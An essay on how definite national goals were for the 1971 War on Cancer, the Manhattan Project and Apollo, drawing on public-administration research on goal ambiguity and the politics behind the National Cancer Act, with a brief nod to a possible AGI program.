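# The 1971 War on Cancer and the fate of megaprojects with ill-defined goals

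## What makes a national goal definite or vague

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the research campaign that the United States government began with the National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on December 23, 1971. The Act strengthened the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the federal National Institutes of Health (NIH) that leads and funds cancer research. Supporters compared the campaign to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and to Apollo, which put men on the moon in 1969. Both programs led to an event that the whole world could recognize. The National Cancer Act named no such event, and people still disagree about whether the campaign has succeeded. A government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, would face a similar difficulty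 because AGI has no agreed definition or test.

The goal of curing cancer was vague partly because the word "cancer" covers about a hundred diseases. In all of them cells multiply out of control and can invade other tissue, but the diseases start in different organs, have different causes and respond to different treatments. The economist Richard Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, pointed out that medicine had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer. Curing testicular cancer was a great achievement, but it did not meet the goal of curing cancer.

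### Four questions to ask of a goal

How definite a national goal is depends on whether it names a state of the world that either holds or does not, whether people outside the program can test if it holds, whether the goal has a date, and whether anybody knows how to reach it.

Clear wording can settle a goal's condition, test and date, but the route depends on knowledge. When too little is understood to plan the work, the program faces a knowledge gap that rewording the goal cannot close. Political scientists make a similar distinction. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung, 2009) describes how Richard Matland separated ambiguity of goals from ambiguity of means in 1995. According to Matland, means can be ambiguous because the technology a policy needs does not exist yet.

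Three goals from the period show how the answers can come apart.

| Goal | Names a condition? | Can outsiders test it? | Has a date? | Known route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land a man on the moon and return him safely (1961) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the end of the decade | In outline |
| Conquer cancer by 1976 (1970) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Carry out the national effort against cancer more effectively (1971) | No | No | No | Yes: a stronger institute and more money |

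President John F. Kennedy set the moon goal when he asked Congress for "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the decade was out (reprinted in Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*). Engineers still had to design and build most of what the trip required, but they did not have to wait for new physics.

A deadline helps only when people know what must be achieved by then. A congressional resolution set 1976 as the date for conquering cancer, but "conquer" could mean several things. If a committee had met that year to decide whether the country had succeeded, one member might have taken the word to mean that nobody dies of the disease, another that most patients recover, and another that scientists understand its causes. They could have agreed on every statistic and still disagreed about whether the goal had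 been met.

The wording about the national effort comes from the National Cancer Act's statement of purpose. It describes the effort but not the result, so the goal is vague but easy to meet, since almost any well-run expansion of the NCI would satisfy it. A goal can also be clear but out of reach, as Kennedy's goal of a moon landing would have been if Abraham Lincoln had set it in 1861 with the same wording and the same nine years to meet it.

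Planning depends on reliable knowledge that a particular step produces a particular result, but it doesn't require knowing why. Nelson's example is scurvy. Sailors learned that limes prevented it long before anyone had discovered vitamins, and the finding was precise enough to act on.

A completion criterion is a stated event or condition that lets outsiders tell when a program has finished, such as the astronauts' safe return. An outcome target is a stated change in the world, usually with a date, such as halving a death rate within twenty years. Meeting an outcome target need not finish the work, since halving the death rate still leaves half the deaths. An input target is an amount of money, staff or facilities, which a program can meet whatever its results. A proxy measure is a number that stands in for something harder to measure, and it can improve even when that thing does not. Five-year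 survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, is often used as a proxy for cure.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses related categories, outputs and outcomes, when it assesses federal programs. Jung cites OMB's example of a job-training program. The number of people who complete the course is an output because it describes the program's own activity, while the number who find a job within a year is an outcome because it describes something outside the program that the public cares about. Many people can complete the course even if none of them find a job.

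### Why success at the moon did not carry over

In July 1969, as Apollo 11 waited to launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought a protest against poverty to the launch site and met Thomas Paine, the head of NASA. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead*, Paine told him that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play". Many commentators were asking more bluntly why a country that could land a man on the moon could not solve the problems of the ghetto. Nelson wrote a 1977 book about this question, *The Moon and the Ghetto*. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) still found the same unevenness, with great advances against many diseases but little progress in how schools teach children.

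In the 2002 paper, Nelson suggests that some fields progress slowly because the applied science beneath their practice is weak. Earlier research by Nelson and Edward Wolff had found that industries advance faster when they draw on stronger sciences. Nelson accepts that money explains some cases, such as drug companies' neglect of certain tropical diseases because poor countries offer them little profit. But it can't explain them all, since many wants stay unmet even though whoever met them would grow rich.

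As Nelson says, this leaves open why some sciences are strong. The proposed answer is that understanding grows where people can change one thing at a time, get a sharp and reliable result, and repeat it somewhere else. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel and chemical engineers could build a pilot plant, but teachers have nothing comparable. A method that succeeds in a laboratory school often disappoints in other schools, partly because nobody can describe exactly what the original teachers did and partly because the lasting effects take years to appear. More research alone does not remove the difference. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill recounts a later comparison by Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson between childhood vaccination and the teaching of reading. Both have been researched extensively, but the research has done far more for vaccination.

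Nelson offers this as a conjecture, but firmly concludes that spending heavily to improve practice in a field nobody understands well is "a poor bet, and a likely waste of money", and that funding the science should come first. Nelson concedes that scientists often make this argument to serve themselves, and warns that building the missing science may take a very long time.

As a national goal, curing cancer falls somewhere between landing on the moon and solving the problems of the ghetto. Treating cancer is closer to engineering than to teaching, because the treatments are mostly physical things, such as drugs and operations, that doctors can specify and repeat. But Nelson cites the long dispute over which breast cancer treatments worked as a case where physical technology did not produce clear answers. Research into environmental causes of cancer has also struggled, because animal tests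 provide little evidence about them.

This argument also shows that clarity and knowledge affect each other, though they are separate. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of lecture slides on the same theme, lists clear, stable and fairly easy-to-assess criteria for better performance among the conditions for rapid progress. People learn slowly when they cannot tell whether a change helped. But these criteria apply to a particular treatment or technique. A trial of a leukemia drug can have a clear test of success even if the national program it belongs to has none, so a vague national goal need not stop scientists from learning.

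### Measuring vagueness in federal agencies

Scholars of public administration have long held that government agencies have vaguer goals than businesses do, but for years the evidence was poor. In surveys, government managers rated their organizations' goals about as clear as managers in private companies did. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey doubted the surveys and examined agencies' documents instead. They defined goal ambiguity as the room a goal leaves for interpretation and, in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (2005), developed measures for four kinds of it.

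The simplest kind, mission comprehension ambiguity, is how hard an agency's mission statement is to read. They scored it with a standard readability formula. Directive goal ambiguity is the room for interpretation when an agency turns its legal mandate into instructions. They measured it by dividing the pages of rules an agency had issued by the pages of statute it administered, reasoning that a vague law needs more rules to fill it in. Priority goal ambiguity is the difficulty of deciding which goals come first. They measured it by putting an agency's number of long-term goals and its number of annual targets on a common scale and averaging the two.

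Evaluative goal ambiguity, the room for disagreement over whether an agency is making progress, matters most for a program with no defined endpoint. Its measure is the share of the agency's performance indicators that are subjective or count only workload. *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006) reproduces the rules for classifying them. Putting a number on a goal does not make it testable by outsiders. For example, the number of parks in "good or improved condition" counts as subjective because officials grade their own parks, and the number of inspections conducted counts only as workload. The safe return of a space shuttle counts as objective, even without a number, because anyone can observe it.

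The sample was 115 federal agencies, including NASA and the NIH. It counts the NIH as one agency, so the NCI has no separate score. Agencies funded by the government rather than by fees or sales scored higher on directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity. Agencies with more complex policy problems scored higher on directive and evaluative ambiguity. Lee explains the second result by arguing that legislators who do not understand a problem cannot specify what an agency should do about it, and that an agency that does not know what causes what cannot easily promise outcomes. If so, knowledge gaps help produce vague goals, and the two explanations for a disappointing program will often apply together.

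In a second article, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) tested whether ambiguity is linked to worse performance. They used a 2000 survey of federal employees that covered managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity were rated lower on all four measures, while those with more priority ambiguity were rated lower only on managerial effectiveness. Oddly, as Jung reports, agencies with harder-to-read mission statements were rated somewhat higher on managerial effectiveness and customer service, which suggests that the wording of mission statements is not what harms performance.

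These are correlations based on employees' opinions of their own workplaces. The regressions included many control variables, but a hard problem may cause both an agency's vague goals and its poor results. A survey of this kind cannot show what would have happened if Congress had given the same agency a sharper goal.

Jung moved from studying agencies to studying 767 individual programs, using the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire OMB used to grade federal programs in the 2000s. The three measures of vagueness resemble the questions about condition, date and test. They are based on how many of a program's goals lack a concrete target, how many blur the line between annual and long-term, and how many concern outputs when they could concern outcomes. One pesticide program, for instance, promised fewer poisonings among workers but gave no figure. Vaguer programs scored lower. *Extending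 the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (Jung, 2014) also reports this result.

I would not put much weight on the link with OMB's scores.

The questionnaire asked whether a program had specific long-term goals that focused on outcomes, so programs with vague goals automatically lost points. Jung's 2009 study uses a better test, the share of their own goals that 97 agencies achieved. Agencies with vaguer goals achieved a smaller share, though an agency can also raise its share by setting easy goals.

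### The case for leaving a goal vague

Many political scientists think laws must be vague to pass, and that the vagueness is sometimes worth accepting. *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews good effects of goal ambiguity alongside the bad ones. The main argument for vagueness is that it helps build coalitions, because legislators who want different things can vote for the same sentence if each can read it in their own way. A member who cared about basic biology and a member who wanted new hospitals could both support a "national effort against cancer". A bill that promised to halve deaths from lung cancer would have started a fight over why lung cancer came first.

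Jung cites a 1984 study by Regan of personal information policy in the United States and Britain, which found that clearer goals threatened more people's turf, provoked more conflict and narrowed the range of possible change. Administrators also have reasons to avoid precision, since they answer to many interests at once and an unclear mandate leaves them more power.

Political attention may make goals more ambiguous. Lee counted how often each of the 115 agencies appeared in presidential documents, the Congressional Record and two national newspapers, along with related signs of interest such as audits and political appointments. Agencies that drew more attention had higher evaluative and priority ambiguity. It is uncertain which causes which, because an agency with contested goals also attracts news coverage. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a president's personal backing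 is enough to give a program a clearer goal.

The other defense of vague goals is that they let managers change course as they learn. If nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, a precise target chosen at the start may be the wrong one, and managers who must hit it will keep working toward it after the evidence has changed. This is a reasonable argument for a field with a large knowledge gap, and it implies that goals should become more precise as knowledge accumulates.

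The evidence on whether agencies' goals become clearer over time is thin and mixed. Lee reports that in Chun and Rainey's data older agencies had less directive ambiguity, which fits the idea that agencies and legislators clarify a mandate over time. Older agencies also had more priority ambiguity, apparently because legislators keep adding responsibilities. Age made no detectable difference to evaluative ambiguity, which determines whether outsiders can judge results. These findings come from comparing old agencies with young ones, not from following any single agency over time.

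## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo knew they had finished

The goal of the Manhattan Project became more precise as physicists learned more. In 1939 the US government set up a small Uranium Committee to look into military uses of fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, which chemists in Berlin had discovered the previous winter. The committee could have completed that task by reporting that a bomb was impossible. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's official account, describes the purpose of the work leading up to the bomb itself as partly "to explore the possibility of creating atomic bombs". *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that the committee got little done until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain. The government then expanded the work and gave it to the Army.

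By April 1943 the Manhattan Project's leaders could describe what they were trying to build. That month the physicist Robert Serber lectured to about fifty scientists at the new bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Spivey, 2023) quotes his opening, which said the object was "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb" powered by a fast neutron chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. In a bomb, this must happen fast enough for much of the material to split before the explosion blows it apart.

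Serber's audience knew that a chain reaction was possible, because a team in Chicago had produced one in December 1942. The Chicago reactor used slowed neutrons and released its energy gradually, so it did not prove that a bomb would explode. Two weeks after the Chicago experiment, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, gave President Roosevelt an estimate of $400 million for the whole effort. Plutonium, one of the two possible bomb materials, had been discovered less than three years before Serber spoke, and a Los Alamos scientist told Spivey that perhaps a microgram of it existed at the time of the lectures. Even so, according to Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer*, the lectures included estimates of how much material a bomb would need and how much damage it would do.

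Serber's goal therefore set a condition for success, and an explosion would be hard-to-dispute evidence that the project had met it. The goal had no date, though the war set a rough deadline. Physicists knew in principle how to reach it but still had large parts to work out.

On July 16, 1945, the project's scientists exploded a plutonium device on a tower in the New Mexico desert, which showed that the design worked. But Serber had described a practical weapon, and the device was not yet a bomb that an aircraft could carry. The project met that part of his description in August, when American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

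### What it meant for the bomb to work

Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, agrees that the project worked if that means it produced atomic bombs for use in the Pacific during the Second World War. But the scientists who first pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany was building one, and wanted to deter its use. Germany never had a serious production program, and it surrendered in May 1945, before any American bomb was ready. By then the planners had turned to Japan and mostly assumed that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one. Late in the project, a group of scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of this change, but Wellerstein reports that nobody in power took their proposals seriously.

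"Worked" can also mean that the bomb ended the war. A test in the desert could not have settled whether it did, and historians still argue about it because there are reasons to think Japan would have surrendered fairly soon anyway.

The stated goal was definite despite these objections. Serber's description of the bomb would have served as well in July 1945 as in April 1943, although the reason for building it had changed. The objections do show a weakness of definite goals, since a program can keep working toward one after the original reason for it has gone. Wellerstein argues that the government had invested so much that its most senior planners could hardly ask whether to finish. They could use the completion criterion to check whether they had a bomb, but they needed some other way to decide whether they still wanted one.

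The enterprise also continued after it had succeeded. The bomb factories declined for a few years after the war, and the country then expanded them far beyond their wartime size.

### Choosing a contest the country could win

Apollo's goal came from Kennedy's search for a space contest the United States could win. On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Eight days later Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets by putting a laboratory in space, making a trip around the moon, landing a rocket on the moon, or sending a man there and back. He also asked if there was any other program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Kennedy had no particular attachment to the moon at this point. In March he had declined to restore money for the Apollo spacecraft,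 which NASA was planning even though no moon landing had been approved.

Johnson put the questions to engineers and officials. Dryden gave NASA's answers in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961) gave his personal assessment in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*.

| Contest | Dryden | von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in orbit | No chance of being first | Not a good chance |
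| People flying around the moon | A chance, by 1966 | A sporting chance, in 1965 or 1966 |
| Instruments landing softly on the moon | The Soviets could do it already if they chose | A sporting chance, in early 1962 |
| A man landing and returning | A chance, in 1967 at the earliest | An excellent chance, in 1967 or 1968 |

The United States had its best chance of beating the Soviets in the hardest contest, landing a man on the moon and bringing him back. Von Braun explained that this would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one. The United States had no such rocket, but the Soviets probably didn't either, so their lead in existing rockets would matter much less. Those rockets might be enough for the easier contests.

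Some of the alternatives were more useful. The United States already led in communications and weather satellites, and Dryden wanted to use that lead to benefit people throughout the world. He conceded that satellites were less dramatic than manned flight, however, and Kennedy had asked for something dramatic. Johnson's goal was leadership, and a dramatic accomplishment would serve as a proxy for it because, as he wrote in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), the world increasingly treated such accomplishments in space as "a major indicator of world leadership".

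According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a NASA committee adopted a moon landing in 1959 as the agency's long-range goal for human spaceflight, after lobbying by George Low, who managed that work at headquarters. In February 1961 a group under Low reported that a safe flight to the moon needed "no invention or breakthrough" and that a landing could take place between 1968 and 1971. The group was right about the feasibility and the dates, but it estimated the cost at $7 billion. *A Meaning for Apollo*, a historical assessment of the program, gives the final figure as $25.4 billion.

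Even a feasible goal needed a president's support. Eisenhower had seen much higher estimates in 1960. When someone compared the venture to Queen Isabella's backing of Columbus, he replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels".

### From one sentence to a series of tests

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade, in a speech that NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reprints. Anyone could check whether all three conditions had been met. A flight around the moon without a landing, a one-way trip or a perfect mission in 1975 would have missed the goal.

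In the same speech, Kennedy asked for money for three other space goals, none of which had a finish of this kind. His requests included $23 million to speed up work on a nuclear rocket that might "some day" make more ambitious exploration possible, and $50 million to make the most of the country's lead in communications satellites. Congress could vote the money, but nobody could say afterward exactly when the goals had been achieved.

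The deadline was partly NASA's choice. Early plans pointed to a landing in 1967, but *The NASA Position*, which recounts the negotiations before the speech, credits the agency's head, James Webb, with persuading the White House to promise only the end of the decade. NASA kept late 1967 as an internal target, which left about two years to deal with problems. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* from November 1962, Dryden explained to Kennedy why the agency disliked promising the earlier date in public. Project Mercury, which put the first Americans in space, had been scheduled to take 18 to 24 months and took 39. NASA could use a tight internal date to keep pressure on its managers without risking the country's reputation.

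A NASA task group had begun planning the work in early May, before the speech. Its report, *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, broke a 1967 landing into its component tasks. But managers could not fit the schedules together until they had decided how to get to the moon. In 1962 they chose lunar-orbit rendezvous, which researchers at NASA's Langley center had set out in *Manned Lunar-Landing through use of Lunar-Orbit Rendezvous*. The spacecraft would enter orbit around the moon and release a small lander. The vehicle for the journey home would stay in orbit until the lander returned to it. Because NASA would not have to land that vehicle on the moon and launch it again, the rocket leaving Earth could be much smaller.

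This choice meant that two spacecraft would have to find each other and join up in orbit around the moon, which nobody had done even around the Earth. NASA practiced with Gemini, its two-man spacecraft, and in December 1965 Gemini 6 and Gemini 7 met in Earth orbit. Gemini 7 also stayed up for two weeks, longer than a moon trip would take, which showed that people could live that long without gravity. There was also a worry that the lander might sink into the moon's surface, but a robotic Surveyor spacecraft landed there in June 1966 and did not sink.

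Each step had a result that engineers could recognize, and they knew why the landing depended on it. Because they also had a deadline, they could foresee delays. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes how George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight in 1963, reviewed progress and found that the first landing might not happen until 1971. With six years left, he cut the planned number of unpiloted flights of the giant Saturn V rocket from six to three and had engineers test all its stages together instead of one at a time. The schedule ultimately depended on the lander, which was not ready until the summer of 1969. Even with a clear goal and a large budget, not all of the work was predictable. According to NASA's account, more money probably would not have produced the lander sooner, because its designers had basic technical problems to solve.

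NASA dates the achievement of Kennedy's goal to July 20, 1969, when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon. But the goal as Kennedy worded it included returning to Earth, which the crew did on July 24. Mission Control displayed Kennedy's words on its big screen, followed by "TASK ACCOMPLISHED, July 1969". Five more crews landed on the moon before the program ended in December 1972, by which time NASA's budget had fallen far below its peak.

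### What the landing stood for

Kennedy told Webb privately at the November 1962 meeting that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system" and that everything NASA did should help in "getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". He said he was "not that interested in space". He thought it was worth reasonable amounts of money, but in his view only the race with the Soviets justified sums that were wrecking the budget.

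Webb wanted the goal to be preeminence in space instead. Kennedy replied that the government had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it, because the Soviets had the bigger rockets. He gave the example of a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford. Everyone told him it made the country number one in the world, but "nobody knows anything about it". A moon landing would prove American preeminence in a way the public could see.

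Webb pressed his case again in a letter to Kennedy nine days later, which Seamans (2005) reprints in *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*. He wrote that the landing "will not by itself create the pre-eminent position we seek", and that preeminence also required work in astronomy, better propulsion, precise launches, university research and much else. This was a serious argument, since a country could land on the moon and still be behind in most of space science. But as a national goal, preeminence would have had the same problem as conquering cancer. No event or date would have marked its achievement, and a rival could have taken it away the following year.

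The landing was an imperfect proxy for prestige too. Kennedy's sentence to Congress did not mention the Soviets. If they had landed first in 1968 and Americans had followed in 1969, the United States would have met the goal but lost the race. Kennedy told Webb that coming second would be "like being second any time". The sentence also did not rule out a joint mission. Kennedy suggested one to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal, and again at the United Nations in September 1963. That month he also worried that the program might succeed and impress nobody. On a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he told Webb that unless the program had some military use, "it does look like a stunt".

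*A Meaning for Apollo* concludes that the program achieved its political purpose. In the book that contains Webb's letter, Seamans (2005), who was NASA's third-ranking official, judges that the landing met both men's goals. Their main evidence is the landing. Wellerstein points out that many Americans at the time thought Apollo was extravagant propaganda, so it is harder to judge how much prestige the country gained than to confirm that it reached the moon.

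Still, the choice was sensible. Kennedy wanted prestige, which nobody could measure, so he asked engineers which dramatic events were possible and committed the country to one that it had a good chance of achieving first. A spectacular event can produce some prestige directly, because prestige depends on what people think, whereas a health program succeeds only if patients get better.

### Whether the science was already known

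Many scientists attribute the success of both projects to what people knew before they began. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then head of that New York cancer center, calls the moon landing "primarily a spectacular engineering effort" and says NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the missions. Cancer researchers, by contrast, still lack some of the basic science. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) extends the argument to the bomb, tracing the Manhattan Project to a solid theoretical understanding of fission, and Apollo to Newton's physics and German missile work of the 1940s.

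Evidence from before the Moon landing suggests that Apollo needed no breakthrough, so the claim does not rest on hindsight alone. Low's group said in February 1961 that none was necessary. Webb later maintained that the technology had been largely within grasp when Kennedy made the decision.

NASA lacked important facts. At the 1962 meeting Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said, "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon." Seamans added that engineers had underestimated the difficulty of the first engine to burn liquid hydrogen by a factor of three. But NASA's engineers knew what they needed to find out and had a good idea of how to do it. They could test the lunar soil with a probe and an engine on a rocket stand. Cancer researchers in 1971 had no comparable test to find out what made a cell malignant.

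The argument is weaker for the bomb. The physics was only a few years old when the Army took over, and basic design choices stayed open long after Serber's lectures. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another, but in 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in reactors would start to fission too early for this to work. They had to switch to a much harder design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and they tested it in July 1945. Wellerstein emphasizes that success was unlikely when the large spending began and that the final cost, about $2 billion, was five times the estimate.

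The Manhattan Project's builders understood why an atomic bomb should work before they knew how to build one, and most of the project's money went on engineering. The plants that made the uranium and plutonium took about 80 percent of it, and Los Alamos took only 4 percent. The laboratory's small share is weak evidence of how hard its problems were, but it fits a project whose leaders knew what they had to make and were struggling to make enough of it.

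Kennedy's goal had to be feasible as well as clear. A promise to put a laboratory in orbit before the Soviets did would have been just as easy for outsiders to check, but Dryden had already told the White House that the United States would lose.

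## How the moon landing became the model for a cancer campaign, 1968–1971

Americans were comparing cancer research with great technical projects long before the moon landing. In December 1946 the Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, predicted that families who lost someone to cancer would not understand why a nation so skilled at destroying life made no equal effort to save it. In mid-1968 the physician Solomon Garb turned the comparison into a political program with his book *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. The political scientist Richard Rettig describes what followed in *Cancer Crusade* (1977), a history of the National Cancer Act available online from the Cancer History Project.

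Garb thought researchers should exploit the leads they already had instead of looking for new ones. He wanted the government to make the cure of cancer a national goal, as it had done with putting a man into orbit. He had learned from the space program that money could buy scientific talent, and that an agency reporting directly to the president had great advantages over one inside a department. He also thought the program had benefited enormously from a clearly defined goal, which a cure for cancer was not.

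The philanthropist Mary Lasker read the book and gave copies to her friends. She had spent years getting more federal money for medical research through allies such as President Lyndon Johnson and Senator Lister Hill. By 1969 both men had left office and funds for cancer research were declining, so she began to seek public support as well. Her talks with Garb, the Boston cancer specialist Sidney Farber and her lobbyist, Luke Quinn, led to the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer.

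On December 9, 1969, less than five months after Apollo 11 returned, the committee bought a full page in the *New York Times* under the headline "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN CURE CANCER." Quinn wrote the text, quoting Farber's belief that "We are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. Quinn also suggested a date, asking, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

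If Farber was right, Nixon's next budget could supply most of what was still needed for a cure. Few newspaper readers could judge how close scientists were, but all of them knew the country had found the will and the money for Apollo. The comparison made it seem that Nixon only had to decide to fund a cure, although the research problem was still unsolved.

### A date that nobody had to meet

Lasker's main ally in Congress was now Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health. He remembered experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. At Lasker's suggestion, he proposed a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, which the Senate approved unanimously in April 1970. He wanted the Panel to recommend what the country should do to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976.

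Quinn meanwhile asked a friend in the House, John Rooney, to introduce a resolution. Rooney was one of the most feared budget cutters in Congress, so his support was a sign of how popular the cause had become. His draft declared the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976" and called on Congress to appropriate whatever funds were necessary. The House unanimously passed a slightly amended version, H. Con. Res. 675, on July 15, and the Senate followed, also unanimously, on August 28.

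Rettig found no one in either house of Congress, the NCI, the American Cancer Society, the Panel or the scientific community who objected to the resolution or called it preposterous. He explains that everyone could benefit from it without having to take responsibility for it. NASA's managers, by contrast, had bargained over Kennedy's deadline because they expected to be held responsible for meeting it.

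The silence is weak evidence that anyone believed a cure would come by 1976. The resolution expressed the sense of Congress but did not provide money or create an agency, and a scientist who hoped for a larger budget had little reason to attack it. Still, some people took the date seriously. When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, some members of Congress were still discussing a cure by July 4, 1976, then four and a half years away, according to The Cancer Letter, a publication that covers cancer policy.

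### Designing a NASA for cancer

Lasker and her allies chose the Panel's members with legislation in mind. Half were doctors and scientists, and the rest included prominent Republican businessmen who could win over the Nixon administration. The chairman, Benno Schmidt, was a Republican who managed a New York investment firm and chaired the board of a leading cancer hospital.

The staff director, Robert Sweek, had managed a nuclear reactor program at the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1969, while driving home from a graduate seminar that had discussed applying the management of large technological programs to domestic problems, he heard Garb on the radio calling for a cancer program like the space program, and wrote to offer his ideas. Once he had the job, Sweek gave the NCI's director, Carl Baker, the ten-volume plan for the reactor. He also sent the Panel's members a foreword on NASA's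 history by James Webb, the administrator who had argued with Kennedy about preeminence in space.

Schmidt thought the crucial questions were about organization, not science. The NCI's director had six layers of officials above him, from the NIH's deputy director for science to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Baker told the Panel that an all-out effort could not succeed under these conditions. He had some grounds for complaint, since congressional auditors later found long delays in the NCI's grant and contract awards. But the delays could be shortened without taking cancer research out of the NIH, and HEW was already giving the NCI more authority over contracts.

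When the Panel discussed a separate agency on September 18, 1970, only five members favored one. Schmidt then tried to persuade the scientists, and Lasker her friends, and by October 7 the Panel had accepted his draft. Rettig finds it remarkable that the Panel reached this conclusion without consulting the leaders of the NIH or HEW.

The members were more deeply divided over who should choose the research. Sweek wanted directed research, in which managers plan work toward a chosen result and usually contract it out. The Panel's scientists wanted grants for projects researchers proposed themselves. In October, after *Science* magazine publicized Sweek's views, the scientists had the words "centralized control" removed from the draft. The final version supported both central administration and generous grants, and one member later admitted, "We fudged the issue".

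On December 4 the Panel recommended to Yarborough's committee that Congress create an independent National Cancer Authority, that the country have a comprehensive plan for conquering cancer, and that spending rise steeply. The Authority's mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time", which kept the undefined goal of the Rooney resolution but dropped its date.

To justify the new agency, the Panel pointed out that the government had sometimes given a major scientific project to an independent agency, with considerable success. Everyone understood this to mean NASA and the Manhattan Project. NASA was an independent agency, but the Manhattan Project was a poor example because the Army had run it.

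The Panel's scientists finished their part of the report nearly two months after the members had agreed on the main recommendations. They identified 103 promising areas of research, including 23 in immunology and 16 in the study of viruses and cancer. NASA's planners had broken a moon landing into tasks that all had to be done, but nobody could say which of the Panel's research areas would lead to a cure, or how many would have to succeed. Rettig notes that the scientists repeatedly acknowledged gaps in knowledge and a need for more basic research. He could find little in their work to answer critics who thought that no major advance was imminent.

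### Nixon and Kennedy compete for the issue

Yarborough had lost his primary and was about to leave the Senate. Edward Kennedy, the youngest brother of the president who had set the moon goal, became chairman of the health subcommittee. His career had suffered badly since July 1969, when he drove off a bridge on Chappaquiddick Island and his passenger died. In January 1971 he lost his post as the Democrats' second-ranking leader in the Senate. The White House still considered him a possible opponent in the 1972 election, and it knew he planned to introduce the Panel's bill.

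In his State of the Union address on January 22, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to look for a cure and called for the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Three days later Kennedy and the New York Republican Jacob Javits introduced the bill, S. 34, as the Conquest of Cancer Act. Some people date the war on cancer from Nixon's speech, though *Cell Fusion in the War on Cancer* mentions 1923 and 1946 as rival dates.

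"Nixon got deeply involved because of Kennedy," Rettig told The Cancer Letter decades later. His book also gives other reasons. Republican businessmen on the Panel had been lobbying the president, and Nixon's budget director, George Shultz, worried that the country was spending too little on research. But the rivalry helps explain why the whole $100 million went to cancer. NIH officials who heard that extra money might be available had tentatively planned to give cancer only $20 million.

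Apollo also came out of a rivalry, but that race could be won only by reaching the moon. Nixon and Edward Kennedy were competing for credit for sponsoring the cancer program, and either could get it years before anyone knew whether the program worked.

The president's comparison did not mean he wanted a NASA for cancer. On February 13 his science adviser, Edward David, ruled one out in a speech to medical educators and said results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. Five days later, less than a month after making the comparison, Nixon himself conceded the main scientific objection to it. In a message to Congress on health, he wrote of the space program: "The challenge was technological; it did not require new theoretical breakthroughs." He added that most medical research still needed such breakthroughs, and that money often could not force them.

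### The scientists' case against the comparison

Kennedy's subcommittee heard the opponents of S. 34 on March 9, 1971. John Cooper, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, testified that cancer researchers had nothing like the scientific understanding that the Manhattan Project and the space program were built on. He wanted to keep cancer research in the NIH because knowledge of cancer had come from work across biology, and nobody could predict which field would produce the next advance. James Shannon, a former head of the NIH, made a similar point in a letter that another witness submitted. He also warned that a separate agency would leave research priorities to "uncritical zealots" and advertising experts.

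Senator Claiborne Pell asked whether cancer would have been conquered if the country had spent Apollo's budget on it over the previous ten years. Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, replied, "absolutely no, we would have put the money in the wrong areas". Planners in 1961 could not have known which research would look important in 1971. This objection is stronger than saying that science is unpredictable, because it explains how a large, well-managed program could fail. But Nixon's officials were telling Congress that the time was right for a major campaign, and if planners would have chosen badly in 1961, it was not obvious why they would choose well in 1971.

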